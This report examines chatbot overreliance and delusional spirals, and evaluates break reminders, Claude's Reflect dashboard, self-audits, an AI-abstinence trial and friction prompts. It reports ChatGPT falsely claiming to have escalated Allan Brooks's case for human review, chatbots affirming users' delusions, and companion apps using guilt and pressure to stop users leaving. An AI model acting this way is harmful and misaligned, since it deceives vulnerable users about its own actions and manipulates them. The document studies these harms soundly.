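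Tech Justice Law, the group representing him, puts the total at more than 300 hours over 21 days, during which he withdrew from his family and his business. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that he had no history of mental illness. He broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Adler later read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that this is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

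The pop-up did not exist in May 2025, so we can only guess when it might have helped Brooks. It would probably have had the best chance on the first long evening, when the idea was exciting but not yet urgent. He might have gone to bed and mentioned the idea to a friend in the morning. Once he believed that the infrastructure the world depends on was in danger, he would not have thought it was a good time for a break, and he would already have dismissed the pop-up many times.

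Brooks spent fourteen hours a day with ChatGPT and took breaks for the other ten or so, but he kept going back. Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man interviewed by CBS News, spent six months on an AI therapy project after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. He would stop at 2 a.m. and start again at 6 a.m. His episode ended after he saw a television segment about Brooks. Micky Small, a screenwriter, stopped believing ChatGPT when the soulmate it had promised her did not appear at a bookshop.

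In all three cases, information from outside the conversation helped, and time away had not been enough. However, three people who spoke to reporters are a skewed sample, because someone who took a break on the second evening, felt silly and dropped the whole thing would not have made the news.

A break could help more if people used it to check what ChatGPT had told them. Small and Nicholls did try to check, but they asked ChatGPT. When Small asked whether her soulmate was real, it replied, "She is not theoretical. She is not imaginary. She is here." Nicholls says that he kept asking whether his discovery was real and that ChatGPT kept telling him it was.

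Adler documents the same pattern in Brooks's transcripts, after Brooks had realised that ChatGPT had misled him. Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he questioned this, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had added a manual one. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

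ChatGPT had made all of this up. It cannot send a conversation for review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how those systems worked, but he told Nolan that the replies were convincing enough to make him wonder. He wrote to the company to ask. If a former safety researcher had to contact OpenAI to be sure, we can't assume that a distressed user would spot the falsehood during a ten-minute pause prompted by a reminder.

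Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team three times and got little help. He first described severe psychological harm and received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. When he objected, the next reply explained that chatbots make mistakes and suggested clicking the thumbs-down button.

Adler proposes nudging people to end long chats and start new ones. After a break, by contrast, the user returns to the same conversation, and the model continues from everything already in it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes have emerged when messages run into the thousands. Starting a new chat may not remove the influence of earlier ones, because ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations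 since April 2025. Small thinks this change set off her own episode and many others. Torous suggests resetting the chatbot's memory as well.

Conversation length is only part of the problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that had gone badly wrong. According to CBS News, its main finding was that the chatbots affirmed grandiose or paranoid ideas where a person would have objected. 404 Media reports that in another study, released in April 2026, researchers presented five models with the same simulated delusional user and found that some were much riskier than others.

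OpenAI may already have a better trigger for reminders than session length. Adler found that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected them to anything that would act on the results. A pop-up linked to those classifiers could respond to flattery even in a short session. It could also suggest showing the idea to somebody else, which is closer to what eventually worked for Brooks.

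### Apps that hold on to people who are leaving

A reminder also has to compete with the conversation it interrupts. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. The study used GPT-4o to play the user in short chats on six apps, sent a farewell after four exchanges and collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used no such tactics in its 200 replies, so they are evidently not inevitable in a companion app.

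The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then choose a farewell message to send. People who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who got a needy reply begging them not to leave stayed for 42 seconds, and those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds.

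Enjoyment did not explain the difference. Curiosity explained it for the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

An extra 82 seconds does little harm, and these were paid participants talking to a companion they had only just met. The effect is more worrying if it occurs every night with a chatbot that someone loves. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to need a long relationship. The company also seems to risk little by using it. When other participants read the same exchange, this reply made them no more inclined to give up the app than a neutral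 goodbye did, whereas begging made them more inclined to do so.

De Freitas and colleagues left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their figures don't show how often it does this. Chen and Hiniker (2026) provide a little evidence in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults about romantic relationships with chatbots and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One man's partner ran on ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When he left for school, it said it wanted to hear all about his day that night. Another participant told his companion on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that he felt better, which could have ended the conversation naturally. It asked him to say more and added, "I've got all the time for you."

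Someone in that position sees an occasional pop-up suggesting a break, while almost every message from the companion gives him a reason to stay. Leaving is harder for him than dismissing the pop-up because he feels responsible for the companion and feels he would be disappointing it. Changing how the chatbot says goodbye would remove that pressure, and would also help people who never see a reminder.

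### What a small interruption can offer

The main argument for break reminders is that they are only a small burden. A pop-up is cheap to build and takes a second to dismiss. It doesn't lock out an accountant with a deadline, and nobody has to decide for her how much ChatGPT is too much. At ChatGPT's scale, even a very weak tool can affect many people. If one in a hundred of its 800 million weekly users saw the pop-up and one in twenty of those stopped (both rates are invented), it would end 400,000 long sessions a week.

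The reminder also supplies a stopping point, which chatbots lack. A film ends, and a phone call ends when the other person has to go, but ChatGPT can keep replying for as long as the user keeps writing. Someone who has drifted from a work question into two hours of chat at midnight may not have noticed the time, and one well-timed reminder could be enough to get them to stop.

The phone studies suggest that break reminders in ChatGPT would have a modest effect at best. Wellspent's users ignored most of the reminders they had set up for themselves. ChatGPT's pop-up is closer to TikTok's prompt, where the company set the rule and the reported reduction in use was tiny. Reminders could also do some harm. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher quoted in University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, warns that telling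 isolated people their companion isn't human may make them feel more alone. A suggestion to take a break could also feel like rejection, but this is only a guess, since it is a different message from the one she discusses.

OpenAI could test whether break reminders help by showing the pop-up to a random half of the people whose sessions run long. It could then compare how soon the two groups stop, how much they use ChatGPT over the following month and how they feel. Phang and colleagues already had most of the tools for this: a survey that appeared inside ChatGPT, a way to link the answers to each person's use, and classifiers that analysed conversations without anyone having to read them. They believe that users should opt in to experiments on emotional wellbeing, which would make the sample less typical. But detecting even a very small effect would take only tens of thousands of people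 per group, and few organisations could recruit that many more easily than OpenAI.

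## Claude's Reflect dashboard and the self-audit

Claude also has break reminders, but users choose when to see them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the reminders in beta on 9 July 2026 along with Reflect, a dashboard that summarises a person's past chats. People can use these summaries to audit their own habits. The hope is that they will then know what to change.

### What Reflect shows and leaves out

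Anthropic's Reflect dashboard, announced in *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), lets users look back over the past one, three, six or 12 months. It opens with a written summary, followed by the user's most active day, busiest hour, number of conversations and main topics, with a percentage for each. Occasionally it shows a broader question, such as what the user would like to keep doing without Claude even if Claude were faster. It ends with advice on four skills: deciding what to hand over, explaining a task, judging the output and taking responsibility for the result.

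Neither time control is a hard lock, as Anthropic explains in *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. Users can set a reminder to appear after a certain amount of daily use, then stop, snooze it or carry on. They can also set quiet hours. If they open Claude during those hours, a message reminds them of their plan, and they can get past it with one click on "Continue". Because people choose the settings themselves, the controls are closer to Phone Dashboard's limits than to TikTok's prompt, but Phone Dashboard made most people wait before they could have more time.

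Reflect is available on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to people who have turned on memory, the feature that lets Claude draw on past chats. The Team and Enterprise plans do not include it, according to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, so people who use Claude through an employer's plan can't use it to review their habits at work. Users can open Reflect only on the web or in the desktop app, but it also includes their phone chats.

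Reflect leaves out incognito chats and any conversation that uses a connected health app. It also leaves out Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet. People probably hand over the most work in these two products. In July, Anthropic promised to add Cowork conversations soon. In September, it began making everything Cowork does available from any chat, so Reflect may now leave out a larger share of people's use.

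Total time spent is also missing. When Engadget published *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* in July, the "Time spent" tab was labelled "coming soon". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) up to 12 November list neither this view nor the addition of Cowork, which suggests that neither has arrived, though the notes might omit small updates. Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, explained the delay in Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* (2026), saying that Anthropic had not been tracking time because the product team did not want to maximise it. But the break reminders already depend on a person's daily time with Claude, so the software must track that time in some form for people who switch them on.

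### Helping people log off or drawing them in

Reflect grew out of research in which users expressed both optimism and anxiety about AI. Linthicum told Engadget that Reflect should help people meet their goals more efficiently "and hopefully get off of Claude". Anthropic worked on it with experts from the Family Online Safety Institute, the MIT Media Lab and a digital wellness centre at Boston Children's Hospital, but does not say what they advised.

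Critics think Reflect also promotes Claude. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* relays an argument from TechCrunch, another technology site, that the dashboard is "quietly selling you on AI". On this view, a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes it feel indispensable. Reflect also recommends Projects, which group related chats so that users don't have to keep explaining the background. Someone who has organised their work this way will find it harder to switch to a rival. TechCrunch compared Reflect to Gmail Meter, a 2012 tool whose statistics showed people how central Gmail had become to their lives.

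Anthropic's own description partly supports the critics. The help page says the dashboard will show users "where you might try something new", and Android Authority also noticed the suggestions for further uses. The question about what to keep doing without Claude comes with an offer to discuss it with Claude, so people are using Claude to decide when not to use it, as Axios pointed out in *Anthropic's Reflection*.

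More use isn't always worse, though. Engadget's reporter had asked Claude a few times to track down executives' statements, and Reflect suggested a fact-checking "skill", a reusable set of instructions. The skill made Claude list a source for each claim and state how confident it was. The reporter found it helpful, and it could reduce overreliance if it leads people to open the sources, although it also gives the reporter another reason to stay with Claude.

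The two aims conflict mainly for people who would be better off using Claude less. Anthropic could show which aim Reflect serves more by publishing whether people who open it later use Claude more or less than similar people who don't. It does not appear to have published any such comparison.

### Watching your own phone use

The closest evidence comes from research on phone use, and it suggests that seeing one's own usage figures does little to reduce use. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction*, Zimmermann and Sobolev (2023) randomly assigned 112 students to turn their screens grey, commit to time limits or only monitor their use. Grey screens reduced screen time immediately compared with monitoring alone. Time limits led to a smaller, more gradual reduction. The students who only monitored their use did not reduce it over the three weeks, according to *Digital Nudges for Screen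 Time Reduction* (2021), a conference paper on the trial.

Every student in the trial monitored their use, so the trial doesn't quite test the effect of monitoring. If their use would otherwise have risen, perhaps because exams were over, monitoring could have held it down without anyone noticing. The trial also found that reducing screen time had no immediate effect on wellbeing or academic performance, so even a dashboard that cut use might leave people no better off.

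Zimmermann (2021), in *Your Screen-Time App Is Keeping Track*, followed 242 people and found that tracking made them better informed about their phone use but was less likely to reduce it. In an online experiment with 139 people, participants preferred tracking to blocking or nudges even though they thought it would work less well. The preference was strongest among those most dependent on their phones. A dashboard may therefore be popular with worried users partly because it requires little of them.

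Better information can also increase use. *Self-report vs. objective data. What impact of monitoring on smartphone use regulation?* describes a three-week experiment in which 60 people estimated their daily phone use and only some of them then saw the real figures. Those who saw the figures became better at estimating. They spent less time on some apps they had underestimated and more on some they had overestimated. By the same logic, a Claude user who learns that she asks for less help with emails than she had feared may decide it is fine to ask for more.

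Reflect asks users questions as well as showing them numbers, and the questions might help more than the numbers alone. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) reports on WellScreen, a tool that asked 25 people to estimate their phone use each day and then report the actual figure. Their positive mood improved by about 10% over two weeks, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence. A trial registered in 2026, *A Randomized Controlled Ecological Momentary Intervention to Improve Digital Self-Regulation and Well-Being*, is designed to test whether uploading screen-time screenshots and reflecting on them in a structured way helps young adults regulate their use. This is closer to what Reflect does, although it still concerns phones rather than chatbots.

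### What a self-audit would have to detect

Suppose a shop owner spends 40 hours with Claude in a month. She files a tax return based on a rule that Claude got wrong, drops a supplier because Claude recommended it, and starts looking for a second shop because Claude called her plan excellent. A useful audit would flag the hours, the wrong answer, the decision she handed over and the flattery she believed.

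Reflect would give her a rough idea of the hours, since it shows her busiest days and how many conversations she had. But the number of conversations is a poor measure of time, because a million-word exchange like Allan Brooks's could count as one conversation, the same as a request for a recipe.

The wrong tax rule is harder to find because Claude writes the summary, and if it still has the rule wrong, it has no reason to flag it. Claude also can't see what she did with the answer unless she mentions it. Many signs of overreliance appear outside the chat. To find them, Liu and colleagues had their 77 participants install a browser extension that recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting on both the chatbot's page and the task page. People who let few errors through tended to edit text after pasting it and to work more independently once they had checked an answer, while the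 heavy copiers kept going back to the chatbot. A dashboard built only from chats would miss most of the editing.

Liu and colleagues hope such signs could eventually trigger help while someone is working, and only when they need it. That would be more useful to the shop owner than a month-end summary, which arrives after she has filed the return. It would also mean letting software monitor her work outside the chatbot. The signs are only correlations, found among participants from two universities who had been told to use the chatbot.

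Reflect has a better chance of detecting the supplier decision, because a chat can show that she asked what to do and agreed at once. Its delegation advice is meant to cover what to hand over and what to keep. But both examples in Anthropic's announcement are compliments, one to a user who reworks email drafts in their own voice and one to a user who settles the strategy before delegating. It isn't clear how bluntly Reflect would tell someone that she had let Claude make a business decision for her.

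She would be asking Claude to assess its own flattery about the second shop. If Claude overrated her plan in the chat, it may well describe the plan as promising in the summary too. Chad Nicholls had the same problem when he asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real.

Anthropic handles emotional dependence especially gently in Reflect. It keeps distressing or sensitive topics out of the opening summary and never gives counts or percentages for them, though links to support may appear. This is kind to someone who opens the page at a bad moment or near a colleague, but it also means that a man who talks to Claude about his loneliness every night won't see how often he does it.

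### Do people recognise their own reliance?

A self-audit works only if users can recognise a problem when they look for one. Many know in general that chatbots make mistakes. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 people, 88% of whom used chatbots for everyday learning. Doubts about accuracy were one of the main barriers to use, but for users, personal help on demand outweighed these doubts.

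Knowing about the risk doesn't always lead to checking. Terzimehić and colleagues cite a survey of 395 students in which about two-thirds of those aged 13 to 16 used chatbots but only 20% revised the output. That share rose with age, to as much as half. They also cite a study of 490 students in which the largest group, almost 40%, reported depending very little on ChatGPT across 13 learning tasks. Self-reports can't confirm how much these students relied on it, and after Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, people reported a fall in AI use that their ChatGPT records did not show.

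People's memories of checking could also be misleading. In the study by Liu and colleagues, some participants questioned a false answer and then accepted it. A month later, they could honestly have said that they had checked it.

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues that Anthropic published in January 2026, looked at how users rate conversations that may be harming them. It used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chatbot will distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a conspiracy theory, declare a partner toxic or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word. Severe cases were rare, at roughly one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

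Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with potential for this harm than to others. When there were signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted, conversations involving distorted judgements or actions had lower approval than usual. But approval stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. Most users never rate a conversation, so the ratings may not be typical, and a classifier can wrongly flag ordinary advice as a problem.

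If the pattern holds, asking people which chats were most helpful is a bad way to find the harmful ones. Once the shelves are empty, the shop owner may regret dropping her supplier, so an audit should wait until she has seen the results. Waiting won't help with a false belief she is still happy with, so she needs a check from outside the conversation for that.

### A sample self-audit

The following monthly audit is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

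1. Before looking at anything, guess how many hours you spent with chatbots last month and how many of every ten answers you acted on were wrong.
2. Pick ten conversations at random from those that are at least a month old and led you to do something, such as send a message or hand in work. Add the two or three with the highest stakes.
3. Check the main claims in each one against a source that isn't a chatbot, and write down what happened afterwards.
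4. Note what you thought before you asked. If you had no view, or dropped it without a new reason, count the decision as handed over.
5. Where the chatbot praised you or took your side, describe the situation to someone you trust without revealing what it said, and compare the two reactions.
6. Compare the results with your guesses and choose one thing to change.

The experiment with 60 phone users gives some support for guessing first, because they got better at estimating once they saw the real figures. But they were estimating time, not wrong answers. The month's delay is based on the thumbs ratings in Anthropic's study. The outside checks are based on the same study and on the cases of Brooks, Nicholls and Micky Small, who all needed information from elsewhere. Step 4 is based only on common sense, and its obvious weakness is that people may misremember what they thought a month ago.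 A note written before asking the chatbot would be more reliable.

If one in ten of the answers a person acts on is wrong, a random sample of ten conversations, each with one answer the person acted on, has a 65% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Finding no errors is weak evidence, because a person with an error rate of 26% would still get a clean sample about one time in 20. With 30 conversations, a person with an error rate of about 10% would get a clean sample that often. Random samples of this size will almost never catch something that happens once in 1,300 conversations, so step 2 adds the conversations with the highest stakes.

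The last step has the least evidence behind it. The phone studies suggest that people can learn a lot about their habits without changing them, so the change should probably be a specific rule or limit rather than a resolution to be more careful.

At ten minutes per conversation, the audit takes about two hours, and few people will do that every month. Anthropic could make it easier, since Reflect already works from a user's chat history. Reflect could pick ten old conversations at random, show what Claude advised in each, and ask the user what happened next. The user would still have to check the answers elsewhere.

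## Two weeks without an AI assistant

A dashboard measures how much someone uses a chatbot, not whether she would be better off using it less. The most direct way to find out is to get people to stop. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States between May and July 2026.

Most earlier experiments, such as the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, gave people a chatbot and observed what happened. Dora Zhao says in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) that AI assistants were already common when the team planned its study. The researchers therefore wanted to know what sustained use does, and interrupting a habit is a good way to test that.

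### How the trial worked

Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in participants' past chats. So most participants were giving up a work tool rather than a companion.

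The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess and to keep dropout rates similar between the groups. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. For other assistants on a phone, the researchers relied on participants' own reports.

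Among those who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their break. The short break did not prevent uneven dropout. About 86% of the long-break group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the long-break group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If lonely people were more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for this and got similar estimates.

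### Less lonely but no happier

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the long-break group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The long-break group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18). In short daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened as the break went on. The gap in time spent socialising also widened, but the average gap over the two weeks could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

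Emotional state, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly. The result for working hours is a little surprising, since losing a tool that speeds up work might make people work longer. Participants may have got less done instead, but the researchers did not measure output.

When the researchers asked the long-break group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of answers described an improvement and another 42% little or no change. Roughly 9% described worse or mixed results. Only 7.7% of answers described turning to people instead of a chatbot, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, although this is the most obvious explanation for the fall in loneliness. Answers more often described seeking out company in general (18.8%) or having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%).

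The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. Time spent socialising after one week accounted for a fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations by the end, and satisfaction with social life accounted for 0.054. This is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomised the break but not the socialising, so something else could explain both the extra socialising and the lower loneliness. Someone who makes a friend at work in the first week will see more people and feel less lonely, with or without ChatGPT. Satisfaction with social life is also so similar to loneliness that the two would probably change together whatever the cause. The analysis was exploratory, and the interval for time spent socialising only just excluded zero.

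### Years of use and minutes a day

People with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely during the break than newer users did (p = 0.02). Daily minutes with AI made no detectable difference (p = 0.97), which matters because time limits reduce those minutes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. For example, an office worker who used to ask a colleague for help with spreadsheets may have switched to ChatGPT two years ago and now use it for only 15 minutes a day. A daily limit of 20 minutes would not affect him, and even a limit of ten might not get him to ask his colleague again.

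This evidence is limited too, because the trial didn't randomise how long people had used their accounts, and early adopters may differ from newer users in their jobs or friendships. Participants also estimated their own daily minutes, and inaccurate estimates could hide a real link between heavy use and benefit. The trial doesn't support the idea that cutting minutes is what helps, but it doesn't show that minutes are irrelevant either.

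### What lasted after the break

Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered another survey. The long-break group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended.

The long-break group reported a drop in time spent using AI of 0.43 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, but their ChatGPT records did not confirm it. In the records, which 326 people shared, the long-break group spent an average of 68 minutes less on ChatGPT over the two weeks than before the trial, or about five minutes a day. That change was not significantly different from the one-day group's. The records cover only ChatGPT, so they would miss a drop in the use of Claude or Gemini. Still, they give no good evidence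 that a two-week break changes habits for long.

The mismatch also raises a question about the loneliness result. If people did go back to their old use, something else must have kept their loneliness down, such as having got used to asking colleagues again. Alternatively, people who had just been paid to go without AI may have been inclined to report that it had done them good, and there is no log to check their reports of loneliness against. But people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too, and the participants didn't.

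Something similar happened when researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports that a month after the break, people who had taken it said they spent 23% less time on the Facebook app than the comparison group did. Among iPhone users who gave the figure recorded by their phones, the difference was only 8% and could have been due to chance. The researchers could also see whose accounts were still deactivated, and nine weeks after the trial, 5% of the people who had taken the four-week break were still off Facebook, compared with 2.5% of the others. A break may therefore have a lasting effect on a few people and very little effect on most.

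### How the gains compare with leaving Facebook or Instagram

Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design of their trial from studies of social media. The largest of these are two trials before the 2020 US presidential election, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*.

| Service given up | Break and comparison | People | Effect in standard deviations |
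|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, 2026 | 14 days or 1 day | 625 | Loneliness down 0.10; no significant change in mood |
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks or 1 day | 1,637 | Wellbeing up 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks or 1 week | 17,802 | Mood up 0.06 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks or 1 week | 13,480 | Mood up 0.04 |

"Mood" here means how happy, depressed or anxious people said they had been. The Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

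In the follow-up survey, mood was 0.08 and wellbeing 0.07 standard deviations better in the long-break group. These differences are about as large as the Facebook effects, but the AI trial was too small to rule out chance. The table therefore doesn't show that giving up AI helps with loneliness but not with mood.

The loneliness estimate may also shrink in a replication. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found. Given their precision, an estimate had to be at least about 0.09 to be statistically significant, so they would have detected a true effect of 0.05 only if chance had nearly doubled it. Estimates shrank this way in the social media research, where seven earlier, much smaller trials found an average improvement of 0.11 and the big trials of 2020 found about half that.

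The 2020 trials also help with the question about daily minutes, because Meta's own records measured use of Facebook and Instagram without relying on participants' memories. Heavier users still did not benefit significantly more than lighter ones. In phone records from some participants, about three-quarters of the time saved on Facebook and all of the time saved on Instagram went to other apps. Zhao and colleagues blocked dozens of assistants at once, which made it much harder to replace one with another.

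### From a paid break to a self-set limit

The AI trial is good evidence that taking AI away for two weeks can make people slightly less lonely, but not that a daily limit would do the same on a smaller scale. Participants had $80 at stake and software blocking their access, while people who set their own limits usually have neither. Participants also gave up all AI use, including quick questions that a friend or colleague could have answered. A daily limit only cuts off the last uses of the day, which may be for things no friend would have helped with.

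The self-set phone limits described earlier cut use by 16%. If the benefit rose in proportion to the time saved, the same cut in AI use would reduce loneliness by 0.016 standard deviations. A trial would need about 60,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Proportionality is a generous assumption, because daily minutes did not predict who benefited.

The study excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI, which probably ruled out many of the people who depend on it most. They might have gained more from a break, or found it unbearable. In the 2018 Facebook trial, the effect on wellbeing did not differ clearly between people who asked for more money to leave and people who asked for less. This is mildly reassuring, but that trial also excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more for the four weeks.

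A limit could also do better than the trial suggests. Someone who sets one already wants to cut down, whereas Zhao and colleagues recruited people who would do so for money. She could also aim it at the use that troubles her and keep the rest. Zhao and colleagues themselves regard total abstinence as neither practical nor desirable for most people, because AI is useful. They would prefer assistants that actively encourage contact with other people, which would mean changing the product. (OpenAI paid the participants through a research grant but had no say in the design or the results.)

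### What people lose without AI

A smaller study from South Korea shows the downsides of stopping more clearly. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten students and professionals who used chatbots heavily to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. The participants relied mainly on willpower, with a website blocker for anyone who wanted one, so this was closer to a personal rule than the American trial was.

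The participants were frustrated, underestimated how long tasks would take, and put some off until the study was over. Several accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. One programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". They also disliked asking people for help. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But two who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot, and several felt that their work was more their own.

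The diaries cover only ten people and have no comparison group, so they can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest why working hours might have stayed the same in the American trial while the work got worse. They also suggest that the contact people gain during a break has a downside, since many had turned to a chatbot precisely to avoid bothering anyone.

Students can also learn less without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers randomly allowed or forbade 211 undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. The students who could use AI learned more, and they used it most often to have concepts explained. In a semester-long comparison reported by UMass Amherst, only one of two sections of a course could use AI, and both did about equally well in written exams without it, although the sample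 was small. Neither result rules out harm from heavier or lazier use, but students who give up chatbots altogether can't assume that they will learn more.

None of these studies compares a limit that people can dismiss with one they can't. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* comes close. Over about two weeks, participants use AI normally, then have a block they can bypass, then a full block, and then use AI normally again. They answer questions three times a day and visit a laboratory, where they do thinking tasks while sensors record their brain activity, heart activity and breathing. Recruitment has closed, but the university's page gives no results. If everyone goes through the phases in the same order, the effect of the stricter block will be hard to separate from the effect of having already spent several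 days using AI less.

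## Friction prompts that slow the user down before an answer

People who give up chatbots for two weeks also lose the help chatbots provide. A friction prompt keeps that help available but makes the user think before seeing the answer. For example, a student who asks whether a historical source is reliable might first have to type her own view, wait half a minute, or press a button to reveal the chatbot's answer. These prompts are meant to improve the user's judgement, but they usually make tasks take longer.

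### Decide first, wait or ask

The idea comes largely from medicine, where a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too quickly can overlook the evidence against it. Checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules that make doctors exclude an alternative are meant to prevent this. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, intuitive judgement when someone is making a decision.

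Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained why, but participants couldn't chat with it. On a quarter of the questions, it recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

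Some participants saw the AI's recommendation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they chose first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or saw it only if they clicked for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation immediately removed the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. They removed the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong recommendations. The three designs did not differ significantly.

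Across all the questions, people removed the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three-quarters from roughly 72% to 67%. This estimate suggests that people lost about as many correct answers when the recommendation was right as they gained when it was wrong.

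Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings barely show this. On a five-point scale of how much people wanted to use the system, the forcing designs scored 3.62 and the others 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. People did find the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong, although they may have liked it less because they caught its mistakes.

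People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, at least on the harder part of the task. When the AI was wrong, the share of this group who got the whole swap right rose from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting which ingredient to remove. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for participants who enjoy thinking least.

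### Six frictions inside a chatbot

A chatbot can write a full paragraph as well as give a recommendation, so users can skip both the thinking and the writing. Chen and Gero built six frictions into a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each of 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone.

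| Design | Mechanism | How it works | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Asks the user to contribute | Needs a prompt of at least 20 words and replies at about half its length | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Asks the user to contribute | Makes the user draft a response, then comments on it and adds ideas | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Restricts access | Blurs the answer unless the user holds down four keys at once | 1.00 |
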